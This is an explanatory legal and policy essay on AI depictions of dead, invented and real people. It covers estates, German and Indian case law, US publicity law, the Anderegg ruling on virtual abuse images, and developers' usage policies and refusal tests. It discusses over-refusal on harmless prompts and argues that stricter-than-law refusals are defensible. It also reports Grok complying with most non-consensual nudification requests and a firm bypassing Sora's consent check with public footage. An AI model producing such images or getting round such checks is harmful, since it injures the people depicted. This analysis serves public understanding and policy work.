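Mark Walters could sue over an invented accusation because he was alive, identifiable and had a reputation to defend. Someone who died decades ago cannot sue or consent, and an invented person has no rights. AI systems depict both as easily as they depict living people, so anyone defending a rule that protects the person shown has to explain whom it protects in these cases.

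### Martin Luther King on Sora

In autumn 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, an app that turns written requests into realistic videos. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025) reports that users soon made clips of dead celebrities, including the actor Robin Williams. Some clips showed Martin Luther King Jr., the civil rights leader assassinated in 1968, using racist language, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*. His daughter Bernice King called the use of his image "demeaning, disjointed", according to Fortune (2025).

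On 16 October, after King's estate asked for action, OpenAI and the estate announced a pause on depictions of him. OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. CP24 (2025) reports that other estates could also ask OpenAI to exclude the people they represent.

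OpenAI had little legal guidance. In almost all of the United States, a family cannot sue for libel of a dead relative. The GDPR does not protect dead people's data either, although EU countries may add their own rules.

James Ravi Kirkpatrick's argument suggests one reason to take Bernice King's complaint seriously anyway. If a deepfake can usurp someone's authority over their own face without their ever finding out, it does not matter that her father cannot feel the insult. Whether that authority lasts after death is a separate question. People generally respect wills, which suggests that some of it does. But a will records what the dead person wanted, and her father left no instructions about AI-generated videos of himself.

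### The actor in *Mephisto*

German law on this question comes from a dispute over a novel. Klaus Mann left Germany in 1933 and published *Mephisto* in Amsterdam three years later. The novel follows an actor, Hendrik Höfgen, who betrays his convictions to build a career under the Nazis. Mann modelled him on Gustaf Gründgens, a famous actor who had once been married to Mann's sister. Gründgens died in October 1963, shortly after a West German publisher had announced the book, and his adopted son sued to stop it. A Hamburg court rejected the claim, but the appeal court banned the novel and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the ban.

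In *BVerfGE 30, 173* (1971), the Federal Constitutional Court separated the two articles behind the general right of personality. Only the living can develop their personality, so protection under Article 2(1) ends at death. But the court thought that allowing the dead to be degraded would contradict the guarantee of dignity in Article 1(1). The state's duty to protect dignity therefore continues after death, but weakens as the memory of the person fades and the interest in an undistorted picture of their life declines.

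Freedom of art weighed against a ban. The judges said that a court must consider how far the work has made the "copy" (the character) independent of the "original" (the real person). If the character is still a portrait, the outcome depends on how far the artist has departed from reality and how badly the falsification damages the person's memory. The judges split evenly over whether the lower courts had applied this test properly, so the ban stood. In 1981 another publisher published the novel in West Germany anyway, and Gründgens's heir did not stop it.

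The Sora clips fare worse than Mann's novel on this test. A novelist changes the name and invents a life for the character, while a video generator is designed to make the copy look exactly like the original. The racist language in the clips also reverses what King stood for, and his memory has hardly faded. A clip of King riding a skateboard would be silly but would probably not violate his dignity, because the protection that survives death is narrower than a living person's control over their image.

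The Constitutional Court later considered a mother's objection to *Ehrensache*, a play based on her daughter's killing, and refused to give the dead girl the special protection that living minors have. IRIS reports that the court also found that the play's sexual scenes did not invade the girl's privacy, because literary works about real events normally mix fact and invention and nobody had obvious reason to take the scenes for a report. Viewers could more easily mistake a photorealistic video of the same scenes for a record of real events.

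Developers could not write a rule from "fades with memory", because two careful readers could easily disagree about whether the public still remembers a minor film star from the 1950s. A model can look up when someone died, though, and German law does set a fixed period for some purposes. For ten years after a person's death, publishing their picture generally requires the relatives' consent, and the Federal Court of Justice has given heirs the same period to claim for commercial exploitation.

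### Indian judges on inherited fame

The Hindi film actor Sushant Singh Rajput died in June 2020, and his father sued to stop films based on his death. In 2023 Justice C. Hari Shankar of the Delhi High Court refused an injunction, holding that Rajput's rights to privacy, publicity and personality had ended with his death and that his father could not inherit them. He added that the film in question drew on published reports that nobody had challenged when they appeared.

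The Madras High Court had taken a similar view in 2021. J. Jayalalithaa, a film star who became chief minister of Tamil Nadu, died in office in 2016. Her niece, Deepa Jayakumar, tried to block the film *Thalaivi* and other dramatisations of Jayalalithaa's life. The judges held that a reputation earned in life ends at death and that relatives do not inherit it.

These rulings fit poorly with the orders for living stars. Delhi judges have written of "proprietary rights" in a celebrity's personality, and heirs can normally inherit property. If the right instead rests on the right to life and dignity in Article 21, it makes more sense for it to end at death. But the Supreme Court has said that Article 21 requires decent treatment of a dead body, so death does not remove every claim to dignity. It would be odd to protect a person's corpse from disrespect but give no protection to a realistic double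 of that person.

Both families were objecting to ordinary films with actors, which contribute to public discussion and which nobody mistakes for real footage. A judge could treat a fabricated recording differently for that reason, but would first have to find someone entitled to complain. India's criminal law offers one possibility by treating an accusation against a dead person as defamation if it would have harmed them when alive and the accuser intended to hurt the family's feelings. That rule protects the surviving relatives, and it would fit King's daughter fairly well.

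### American states and the length of fame

American states start from the commercial right of publicity, which survives death more easily because courts treat it as property. King's estate helped establish this by suing a company that sold plastic busts of him. In 1982 Georgia's Supreme Court held that the right passes to a person's heirs, even if the person never made money from their fame. Justice Charles Weltner agreed that the company should lose but warned that such an open-ended right threatened free speech.

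The states differ widely on how long the right lasts.

| State | Right of publicity after death |
|---|---|
| Wisconsin | None; the statute covers living people |
| Tennessee | 10 years, and longer if commercial use continues |
| New York | 40 years, for residents who died after the law took effect in May 2021 |
| California | 70 years |
| Indiana | 100 years |
| Georgia | The 1982 ruling set no limit |

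The law that applies usually depends on where the person lived at death. Marilyn Monroe's executors had argued that she was a New York resident, which reduced her estate's taxes. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that the company that owned her rights was bound by that position. New York did not recognize a right of publicity after death at the time, so the company could not stop others from selling photographs of her.

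Most of these laws target advertising and merchandise, so they would not cover a King clip made as a joke. New York and California have added rules on digital replicas. New York's applies to performers who appear as fictional characters in scripted works or in live musical performances, and a clear disclaimer is enough to comply. Since 2025 California has required consent for realistic replicas of dead personalities in films and recordings, with exceptions that include news, satire and documentaries. A racist sketch that its maker calls satire might fall within the Californian exception, but the German judges would still consider the damage to King's memory.

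### What an estate can block

OpenAI's opt-out gave King's estate more than any of these laws clearly guaranteed. Software can also apply it easily by checking a name or face against a list, without anyone having to decide whether a joke is degrading.

The weakness is in who gets onto the list. Harriet Tubman has no company managing her image, and most dead people have no estate that watches the internet. An unknown teenager who died last month has neither, though a fake video would hurt the teenager's parents far more than one of a celebrity would hurt a licensing agent. Estates of notorious people could also use the list. If the heirs of a segregationist politician asked a video tool to exclude him, a teacher could no longer use it to re-create one of his speeches.

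An estate's decisions may not reflect what the dead person would have wanted. In 2018 the company that licenses Martin Luther King Jr.'s words let Ram Trucks use one of his sermons in a Super Bowl advertisement, although King had criticized advertisers in that sermon for persuading people to buy cars. The King Center, which his daughter Bernice King runs, said it had not approved the use. If a family or business decides whether to consent after someone's death, requiring consent protects the relatives' feelings and income at least as much as the dead person's dignity.

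A developer could protect the two interests with separate rules. The first would prohibit realistic clips that make any dead person, with or without an estate, express something they plainly opposed or appear in sexual scenes. The second would allow everything else unless close relatives object, for a fixed period such as ten years. The first rule requires judgement about what someone stood for, which is easy for King and hard for a minor poet. The second is mechanical, except that somebody has to verify that the person objecting is a relative.

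### The home and the fictional child

When a person is invented, there is no family or memory to protect. The hardest case is sexual material showing minors who do not exist, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ruled on in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026).

Prosecutors charged Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, with producing, distributing and possessing obscene AI images of minors, and with sending such material to a child under 16. The first three charges relied on section 1466A of the federal criminal code, which applies even if the minor does not exist. The government conceded that the images showed no real child. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and on 25 August 2026 three appeal judges unanimously upheld the dismissal. They relied on two Supreme Court decisions together, because neither alone would have supported the dismissal.

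In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing obscene films at home. Although the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, the Court held that the state has "no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house", what to read or watch. *Stanley* therefore protects a person's home and private thoughts, regardless of the material's value. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court made an exception for sexual images of real children. It reasoned that banning possession protects the victims because the images are a lasting record of their abuse and because a ban reduces demand for further abuse.

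*Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) concerned a 1996 law against images that appeared to show minors in sexual conduct, even if no child had taken part. The law also covered work that was not obscene, and the Court pointed out that one of Shakespeare's most famous lovers is 13. It struck the ban down and rejected four reasons the government had given for it:

- Offenders could use the images to seduce children. The Court answered that a state may not ban what adults can see merely because it might reach children.
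- The images could encourage abusers. The Court said that this needed a much stronger and more direct link to crime.
- Banning fakes would shrink the market for real images. The Court found this implausible, since people who could sell fakes would have less reason to risk prison by abusing a child.
- Prosecutors would struggle to prove which images were real. The Court held that the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

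Congress responded in 2003 with section 1466A, which is limited in relevant part to obscene images. *Stanley* protected the possession of obscene material at home, and *Osborne* did not apply to Anderegg's possession charge because there was no real child. The government needed a new reason for an exception to *Stanley*, but the appeal judges found that it had offered the same four.

The government had also tried to distinguish *Stanley* by arguing that Anderegg's laptop and software had crossed state lines, but the judges replied that Stanley's films almost certainly had too. They also rejected the idea that *Stanley* covers only obscene material about adults, because that decision depended on where the films were, not on what they showed.

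One objection to the judges' use of *Free Speech Coalition* is that the Supreme Court rejected those reasons in a case about a law that also covered serious drama. A weaker reason might be enough to ban material that, by definition, has no serious value. But *Stanley* protected worthless material too, and a change in technology does not allow lower courts to revise the Supreme Court's reasoning. The judges admitted to "some misgivings" about the result.

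### What remains a crime

The charges for production, distribution and transfer continue. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, explains that the trial judge refused to extend *Stanley*, which concerned only possession, to production. A person may therefore have a constitutional right to keep an image that it was a crime to make. This is consistent with *Stanley*, which did not give anyone a right to sell obscene films either, but the right protects very little when the owner of the image also made it.

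Other courts have read *Stanley* narrowly too. According to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, the judge in *United States v. Yener* (January 2026) followed the reasoning of the trial judge in *Anderegg* but upheld a possession charge because the defendant's phones were at a diner and in a storage unit. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images of children, whether or not the children were real. In March 2026, Seaton asked the Supreme Court to take the case (Hall and Carpenter 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

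An AI company has even less protection. A service that generates an image on its own servers and sends it to a customer is producing and distributing that image, and *Stanley* does not protect production or distribution.

### What the concurrence asked

Judge John Lee wrote the court's opinion and a separate opinion that Judge Joshua Kolar joined. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces both. In the separate opinion, Lee asked the Supreme Court for more guidance on the First Amendment and virtual abuse material "if an appropriate case should arise", but he did not propose a particular rule.

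Lee recalled that Justice Clarence Thomas had anticipated the problem in 2002, writing that if technology made it impossible to prosecute people for real abuse images, the government might have a compelling interest in regulating a narrow category of lawful images. Pfefferkorn notes that Thomas is the only member of the 2002 Court still serving. Lee also pointed out, though the government had not, that researchers had found hundreds of real abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators.

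Commentators have supported the request. In *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, Lyons (2026) thinks the scale of AI-generated material at least warrants reconsidering the reasons behind the 2002 decision. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) also wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

### A prohibition without a victim in the picture

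A rule that rests only on the rights of the person depicted does not cover Anderegg's images, because they show no real person whose consent was needed or whose dignity, privacy or reputation the pictures themselves could harm. The TAKE IT DOWN Act and Minnesota's nudification ban both require an identifiable person, so neither applies.

The same gap exists for invented adults. Suppose someone generates a tearful nurse who says her hospital is hiding deaths. No real nurse can complain, and the clip would not clearly be a deep fake under the EU's AI Act, which defines deep fakes as content resembling *existing* people, places or events. The people wronged are the viewers and perhaps the hospital, so a rule against the clip has to rest on deception. Deception does not explain what is wrong with Anderegg's images, which would be no better with a label. For invented minors, the Amsterdam judge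 in the Grok case relied on a general rule about wrongful conduct, while most American arguments rely on harm to real children or on public morals.

### Harm to real children

Harm to real children is the more persuasive ground, because everyone agrees that the state should protect them. The most interesting new form of this argument concerns training data. The 2002 Court assumed that virtual images involved no children, but if a generator learned from photographs of abuse, real victims contributed to its output without choosing to. *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* (2026), from the child-protection group PACT, makes this point, noting that such material "is not created in a vacuum".

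But the argument doesn't cover a model whose developer removed every abuse image from its training data, or Seaton's hand-drawn cartoon. Nobody could tell by looking at a picture whether it came from such a model. The argument is better suited to regulating what companies train on than what people possess.

Evidence that the images cause abuse is mixed. The appeal judges cited a 2021 US Sentencing Commission study in which 43.9% of people convicted of possessing real abuse images had also engaged in aggravating conduct. The commission had earlier reported that most research did not show that viewing such images, without other risk factors, causes people to offend. Both can be true if people inclined to abuse children are also more likely to seek out the images. The use of the images to groom children is a more concrete danger, and judges have seen it in many cases, but a law against showing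 the material to a child deals with it directly.

The burden on investigators has grown most since 2002. Reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children with a link to generative AI rose from about 4,700 in 2023 to 400,000 in 2025, according to NAAG. The total includes typed requests and attempts to upload known images, so not every report involves a realistic image of a child who does not exist. Still, searching for invented children takes police time away from finding real ones, and offenders can disguise photographs of real abuse as AI output. Thomas described this situation, and it is probably the government's best argument if the government can produce figures on cases that failed for this reason.

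### Public morals

A ban based on morals needs no such evidence. On this view, the images are wrong because they treat children as sexual objects, whether or not anyone copies what they show, and a community may refuse to let them circulate. Obscenity law already works this way. A work is obscene if an average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest, if it is patently offensive, and if it lacks serious value. In *Restoring Obscenity Regulation in an Internet Age*, the law professor Candeub (2026) argues for reviving obscenity law and is encouraged by the Supreme Court's decision to uphold a Texas law on age checks for pornographic sites.

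The objection to banning such material on moral grounds is that moral disapproval has justified many bad laws. Censors once banned James Joyce's *Ulysses*, and states punished gay sex until the Supreme Court held in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003) that a majority's moral views were not reason enough. Morality also cannot justify a ban on possession at home unless the Court overrules *Stanley*, which rejected the state's claim to control a person's private thoughts. Prosecutors also seem to be focusing more on victims. *The Myth Revisited* (Kinsley, 2026) finds that over the last decade obscenity law has shifted from enforcing community morality to protecting personal privacy. That shift leaves out invented people, who have no privacy to protect.

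A company does not need to settle this argument, because the First Amendment does not stop it from refusing. It should not copy the obscenity test, because a model cannot determine the standards of a user's community or judge one picture as part of a whole work. A flat rule against sexual images of anyone who is, or appears to be, under 18 is much easier to apply, because it doesn't depend on who the person is or whether they consented. Readers will disagree about whether some figures are 17 or 22, as happened with the fictional girl in the Amsterdam case, but refusing in those cases does little harm. Writing needs more care, because a novel or a survivor's memoir may have to describe abuse in order to condemn it.

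Such a rule works on a company's own servers, but Anderegg allegedly used a model on his own laptop, where no provider could refuse or report his requests. The main restraint there is the criminal law whose limits the judges were deciding.

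## The rules AI developers write for their own models

When a model runs on a company's own servers, the company can refuse a request long before a court is involved. Developers publish their rules for this in model specifications and in usage policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a product. A ban in a usage policy achieves little unless the company also builds it into the product. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* already forbade users to depict people "in a pornographic manner" in January 2025, a year before the scandal in which Grok produced millions of sexualised images of real people.

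### Four companies' rules on real people

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban defamation, impersonation, intimate content made without consent, political campaigning, and election interference. They also ban using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", which is close to the German question of whether an audience would take a clip for a recording. They contain no exception for satire, although satire that nobody could mistake for a recording would not confuse authenticity.

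The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which covers the model's own conduct, groups its rules under five values. OpenAI introduced this version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One value is harm minimisation, which means keeping to firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

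An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), turns such values into instructions about real people. The model may give out a mayor's office number but not her personal one, even if it appears online. It may write a persuasive speech about a candidate for a general audience, but not a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. OpenAI was considering allowing erotica for adults at the time, but drew "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so these examples are probably still a fair guide.

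OpenAI has set different rules for different products. In March 2025 it let ChatGPT's image generator draw adult public figures unless they opted out. Sora 2, launched six months later, blocked depictions of living public figures unless they had opted in.

Anthropic relies more on its model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has a short list of "hard constraints", which it notes is not a full list of things Claude should never do. The only one about depictions forbids child sexual abuse material. Claude should weigh costs and benefits when asked for a fake nude of an adult or an invented scandal. It should consider how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it would affect and whether anyone consented, as well as the educational, creative and social value of the answer. The constitution mentions defamation only in passing, as a possible legal concern. Anthropic's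 separate usage policy is more like its competitors' and bans sexually explicit content, deceptive impersonation and election misinformation.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans impersonating "an individual (living or dead)" without disclosure in order to deceive. It also prohibits intimate images made without consent and deceptive claims about democratic processes. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also mentions journalism. A satirist cannot tell from either text whether a particular clip would qualify for an exception.

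xAI's current policy appears under the name SpaceXSI and is much more specific than the one from 2025. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), dated 14 August, forbids users to undress real people, to place their likeness in "an intimate or sexual context", to impersonate them deceptively, or to portray them in a false light. It also forbids any content that is illegal "in the relevant jurisdiction".

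| Subject | OpenAI usage policies | Anthropic constitution | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of adults | Banned without consent | Weighed; explicit content is off by default | Banned, with possible exceptions | Undressing real people and pornographic likenesses banned |
| Impersonation | Banned | Weighed as a possible harm | Banned if undisclosed and meant to deceive | Banned if deceptive |
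| Politicians and elections | Campaigning and interference banned | Fraud, voter suppression and mass disinformation count as illegitimate | Deceptive claims about democratic processes banned | No specific rule |
| Satire | No exception | Creative value counts in favour | Possible artistic exception | No exception |
| Private facts | Unauthorised sharing and profiling banned | Privacy is one value among many | Violating privacy rights banned | Violating privacy and doxing banned |
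| Defamation | Banned | Noted as a legal concern | Not named | Banned, with false light |
| Main vocabulary | Rights, then prohibited uses | Harm and competing values | Prohibited content | Legality and prohibited uses |

OpenAI uses the language of rights most openly, stating in its policies that everyone has a right to safety and that people are entitled to privacy. But a usage policy is an agreement between a company and its customers, so someone whose face a user has misused normally has no claim against OpenAI under it. Google has a form for people to report that someone generated their likeness in the Gemini app without consent, but they cannot use it to request the content's removal.

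SpaceXSI's policy borrows the most from law, which makes parts of it hard for a model to apply. For example, "the relevant jurisdiction" could mean where the user, the victim or the viewer lives, and Grok has no information about the last two.

Anthropic's list of factors resembles the criteria that the European Court of Human Rights uses to balance privacy against expression. That court's judges hear from both sides, but Claude usually has only the user's account and cannot verify it. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different people had sent the same message and choosing the response that works best across all of them. American judges reason similarly in overbreadth cases. The method suits a request for a rude poem about a president, since nearly all the senders want a laugh and the rest can do little damage with it. It is less helpful for a realistic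 video of the president, because one sender in 1,000 could do serious harm with it and Claude has to guess how many senders would.

### From a document to an output

The developer first uses its document in training. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution to generate synthetic training data and to rank responses. In the basic method, a model writes several answers to a request and another model judges which one fits the text best. Training then makes answers like the winner more likely. The finished model tends to answer in line with the document but does not necessarily consult it when answering.

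OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why its models fall short of the Spec. Training can lag behind a revision, and no training covers every situation. A model may also learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons and then go wrong on an unfamiliar request. For example, a model that has learned to refuse requests for nude pictures of film stars might be refusing because they are famous rather than because they haven't consented, and would then generate a nude picture of a schoolteacher who hasn't consented either.

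OpenAI also acknowledges that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use". Some rules deal with this by specifying what the model should assume. Under the 2025 Spec, a model should assume that a user who asks it to translate or summarise a text has the rights to provide it. That assumption is harmless for most documents, but it would be a bad one for requests to undress people in photographs, where the EU's Court of Justice and the Amsterdam judge both started from the absence of consent.

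The company, or a business that builds on its model, can also give the model written instructions before a conversation starts. These *system prompts* can supply facts the model lacks, such as the date of an election or the user's country, and the company can change them within minutes. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, while other labs generally keep theirs private, according to Lawfare. A system prompt works only if the model follows it, and a determined user may get the model to ignore it.

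Filters run separately from the model. One checks the request, another checks the finished picture, and either can block it. An output filter can detect nudity or match a face against a list, regardless of the user's wording. It cannot detect whether the person consented or whether a caption will explain that the picture is a joke. Companies can adjust filters by place, as xAI did when it switched off nudification for users in Minnesota. The help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes using automated systems and human review to find misuse, which includes using someone's image without consent.

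Unlike the other methods, consent systems provide evidence that the person depicted agreed. Sora 2 let people record a short video of themselves speaking and moving their heads, then choose who could put them in clips. They could withdraw permission later. If the software can tell a live face from a fake one, the recording shows that a person with that face took part, though someone may have pressured them into it. Within a day of the launch, Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, said it had got past the check using public footage of well-known executives and entertainers.

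### How often models refuse

The clearest evidence on unlawful depictions comes from a Reuters test in January 2026. Nine reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and their colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, telling it that the people shown had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round. About two weeks later, after xAI had announced new restrictions, it complied with 29 of 43. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests. The sample is small and the reporters chose the wording, but a gap this large between companies with similar written bans must come from how they built the bans into their products. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that X's safety team said again in April that it prohibited such images, but that sexualised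 deepfakes of famous women were still on Grok.com until journalists asked about them.

When OpenAI launched Sora 2, it reported testing the system with thousands of prompts written to defeat the safeguards. The system stopped 98.4% of those seeking sexual videos with a real person's likeness, and wrongly blocked a few per cent of harmless prompts. Ordinary users are less skilled than OpenAI's testers, so the real failure rate may be lower. A 1.6% failure rate would still produce 16,000 videos from a million attempts. A provider with that record could argue that it meets the EU's new standard of "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, but it might breach the Amsterdam order if a single image is enough to violate it.

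Rules about identifiable people also do not cover other deceptive videos. In October 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked Sora 2 to illustrate 20 false news claims and received convincing videos for 16 of them. One showed a Moldovan election official destroying ballots. A ban on using a real person's face would not block that video if the official is invented.

Voice-cloning services had weaker consent checks. In March 2025 Consumer Reports tested six of them by uploading publicly available recordings. Four had no technical means of checking that the speaker had agreed, and some of these only asked the user to tick a box. One of the four was Lovo, the company that Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued in New York.

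The best-known large test of the opposite error, refusing harmless requests, is OVERT, a benchmark for image generators published in May 2025. Across nine categories, it has 4,600 prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, along with 1,785 that are harmful. Leading generators often refused the harmless ones. The researchers also tried rewriting prompts to avoid refusals, but this often changed what the prompts asked for. A language model wrote the prompts, so they may not resemble what people really ask for. None of these tests set out to measure how often models refuse lawful satire of a real politician, which is the figure a judge would most need to decide whether a safeguard restricts too much speech.

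### Do written principles settle hard cases?

Two models trained on the same principle can treat the same request differently, because the wording leaves room for interpretation. Luxi He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that courts limit disagreement about a statute by publishing reasons, hearing appeals and following shared rules of interpretation, while AI training has nothing comparable. They tested two remedies on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. The first was to rewrite ambiguous rules until a panel of interpreters agreed more often on how to apply them. The second was to give the interpreters instructions for reading rules, similar to the canons that judges use. Both made the panel's judgements significantly more consistent.

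This result is good evidence that drafting matters, and it supports defining a usable specification partly by whether two careful readers agree. But readers could agree completely on a rule that forbids every picture of a politician, and it would still be a bad rule. The conversations were also general, so the result shows little about how much agreement is possible on whether a clip is satire.

For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases. Such divergence was a good sign of a fault in the written rules, either a contradiction between two principles or wording that allowed opposite answers. Models asked to judge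 whether an answer complied with OpenAI's Spec also often disagreed with one another.

OpenAI compares its Spec to a constitution that needs something like case law to settle unforeseen situations, so it includes worked examples. Mowshowitz criticises many of the examples in the October version because the right answer is obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach what to do when the reasons conflict. Court cases seldom have this problem, because people mostly litigate disputes that both sides think they can win. A collection of examples about real people could borrow from cases such as those over Ron Sommer's lengthened face and Aniruddha Bapu's ride on an eagle, which are much more instructive than a plain request for a sexual deepfake.

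Anthropic doubts that more rules are the answer. Askell and Carlsmith, who led the writing of its constitution, argue that rules fail in situations nobody foresaw, and that training on a narrow rule can teach a model a bad general lesson. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help may learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Askell and Carlsmith accept that firm rules are better where mistakes are severe, where judgement is unreliable, or where flexibility would invite manipulation.

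Sexual images of real adults meet all of those conditions. The damage can last for years, the model cannot check consent, and users have a strong reason to lie about it. The constitution's own reasoning would therefore justify a flat rule, and leaving the matter to the usage policy is harder to defend. With satire, by contrast, wrongly refusing or wrongly agreeing to a request usually does limited damage, and a rule simple enough to apply mechanically would miss much of what makes satire valuable.

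### Law and human rights as a target

Some scholars want developers to take their standards from law instead of writing their own. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, even if the person instructing them wants otherwise. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt et al., 2026) proposes that legal methods of interpretation could guide how AI systems reason about rules in general. The appeal of relying on law is its legitimacy, since legislatures and courts answer to the public in ways that a company's policy team does not. They have also already worked through many conflicts between one person's speech and another's reputation.

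The proposal works best where the law forbids something outright, as with child sexual abuse material. It gives much less guidance on depictions of public figures, because courts disagree and many of their orders are provisional. A rule to obey the law also does not specify which country's law a model should follow when an American user asks for a clip of a German chancellor.

Developers can base their rules on human rights, which nearly all governments at least profess to accept. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, as well as on Apple's terms of service, according to *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following*. The Declaration protects privacy and reputation in Article 12 and freedom of expression in Article 19. The constitution turned these into separate instructions, one to prefer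 the answer that most respects everyone's privacy and reputation, and another to prefer the answer that most respects freedom of opinion and expression.

In the training method Anthropic described in 2022, the software picked one principle at random for each comparison between two answers. If the request was for a cruel sketch about a minister's marriage, some comparisons would have favoured refusing and others writing it, and the finished model's behaviour would have depended on how they averaged out. A judge balancing two rights would consider them together. In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to consider privacy, creativity and political freedom together, but lists them "in no particular order". This is closer to what judges do, but the constitution gives Claude nothing like the precedents from which judges learn how much weight each right usually carries.

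### A prime minister in swimming trunks

A single request shows how far these rules diverge. Suppose that a week before an election, a user uploads the official portrait of a serving prime minister in a suit and asks for a realistic video in which he stands by a pool in swimming trunks and announces that he has cancelled the vote. The user says it is satire.

In India, the 2026 rules would require the company to take reasonable measures against the clip if it is likely to deceive, even though the user calls it satire. A clip of a prime minister cancelling an election probably meets that test. If the trunks make the joke obvious, the company need only add a label and a marker of origin. The prime minister could still ask the Delhi High Court for an injunction under Article 21, and the result might depend on the judge. Justice Arora wants to hear from parodists before deciding, but Justice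 Jyoti Singh restrained a video because it ridiculed Swami Ramdev.

A German judge would separate the message from its form. The user may express the opinion that the prime minister treats elections carelessly. But if an ordinary viewer would take the clip for a recording, it also contains a false statement of fact. The prime minister would then probably get an injunction, as the German government did over the fake speech by Olaf Scholz. The trunks count in the user's favour because they suggest a joke. They also create a problem under the Sommer decision, because the generator has to invent the prime minister's body, and viewers may think it is really his.

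In **California**, the equivalent figure would be the governor. The state's ban on deceptive election fakes violated the First Amendment when applied to Christopher Kohls, and a court would probably reach the same result for this user. If the clip is too absurd to believe, *Hustler* protects it. If people believe it, the governor could sue for defamation but would have to prove actual malice. The narrower law on voting facts that Judge Mendez suggested would fit the announcement well, and the trunks would make little difference.

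They would matter most in the Netherlands. The Amsterdam order probably forbids Grok to change his suit into trunks, and it makes no exception for his office or for the joke. The order does not cover the false announcement. The EU's ban on nudification systems does not apply to the image, because his intimate parts stay covered.

Minnesota's nudification law covers the clip if it shows a chest or inner thigh that the portrait hid and viewers would believe the body is the prime minister's. An appeals court has suspended that law, at least for xAI. If the user had uploaded a photograph of the prime minister on a beach, the edit might have revealed nothing new, in which case the law would not apply. Minnesota's separate law on election deepfakes could cover the announcement, but only once someone spreads it.

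OpenAI's policies lead to a refusal because he has not consented and the clip could confuse viewers about whether it is genuine. The clip is arguably election interference too, but swimwear alone is unlikely to count as intimate content. SpaceXSI's policy forbids undressing real people, so Grok should refuse over the trunks, whatever he announces. The company's January announcement gave only bikinis as an example, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), which leaves some doubt about men's trunks. X also said it would block images of undressed people where they are illegal, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026), so the outcome might depend on the user's location.

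The disagreement is easier to see if the request is split in two.

| Rule | In a suit, cancelling the election | In trunks, opening a diving contest |
|---|---|---|
| India | The tool must block it if it is likely to deceive | The same test applies, and a Delhi judge might restrain it anyway |
| Germany | Unlawful if it passes for a recording | Possibly unlawful, because the body is invented |
| California | Protected unless it is defamatory | Protected |
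| Netherlands, Grok order | Not covered | Forbidden |
| Minnesota | Spreading it may be a crime, but the tool is not covered | The tool may not make it, if the law survives |
| OpenAI | Refuse | Refuse if it could pass as real |
| SpaceXSI | Refuse if it is deceptive | Refuse |

A developer that writes one rule for the whole world is likely to adopt the strictest answer in each column and refuse both videos. A cartoon would avoid almost every objection, except possibly a Delhi injunction against ridicule. But the Californian user would lose the realism, which American law protects.

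### When a company refuses more than the law requires

Private companies are generally free to set rules stricter than the law requires. OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. although American law gave his family little help, and most people would probably agree that this was decent. A company cannot fine or imprison anybody, and a user it turns away can go elsewhere. Overly cautious mistakes are also easier to reverse than a fake that has already spread. And a developer that makes pictures for hundreds of millions of people in dozens of countries cannot ask a lawyer about each one, so it needs rules with some margin for error.

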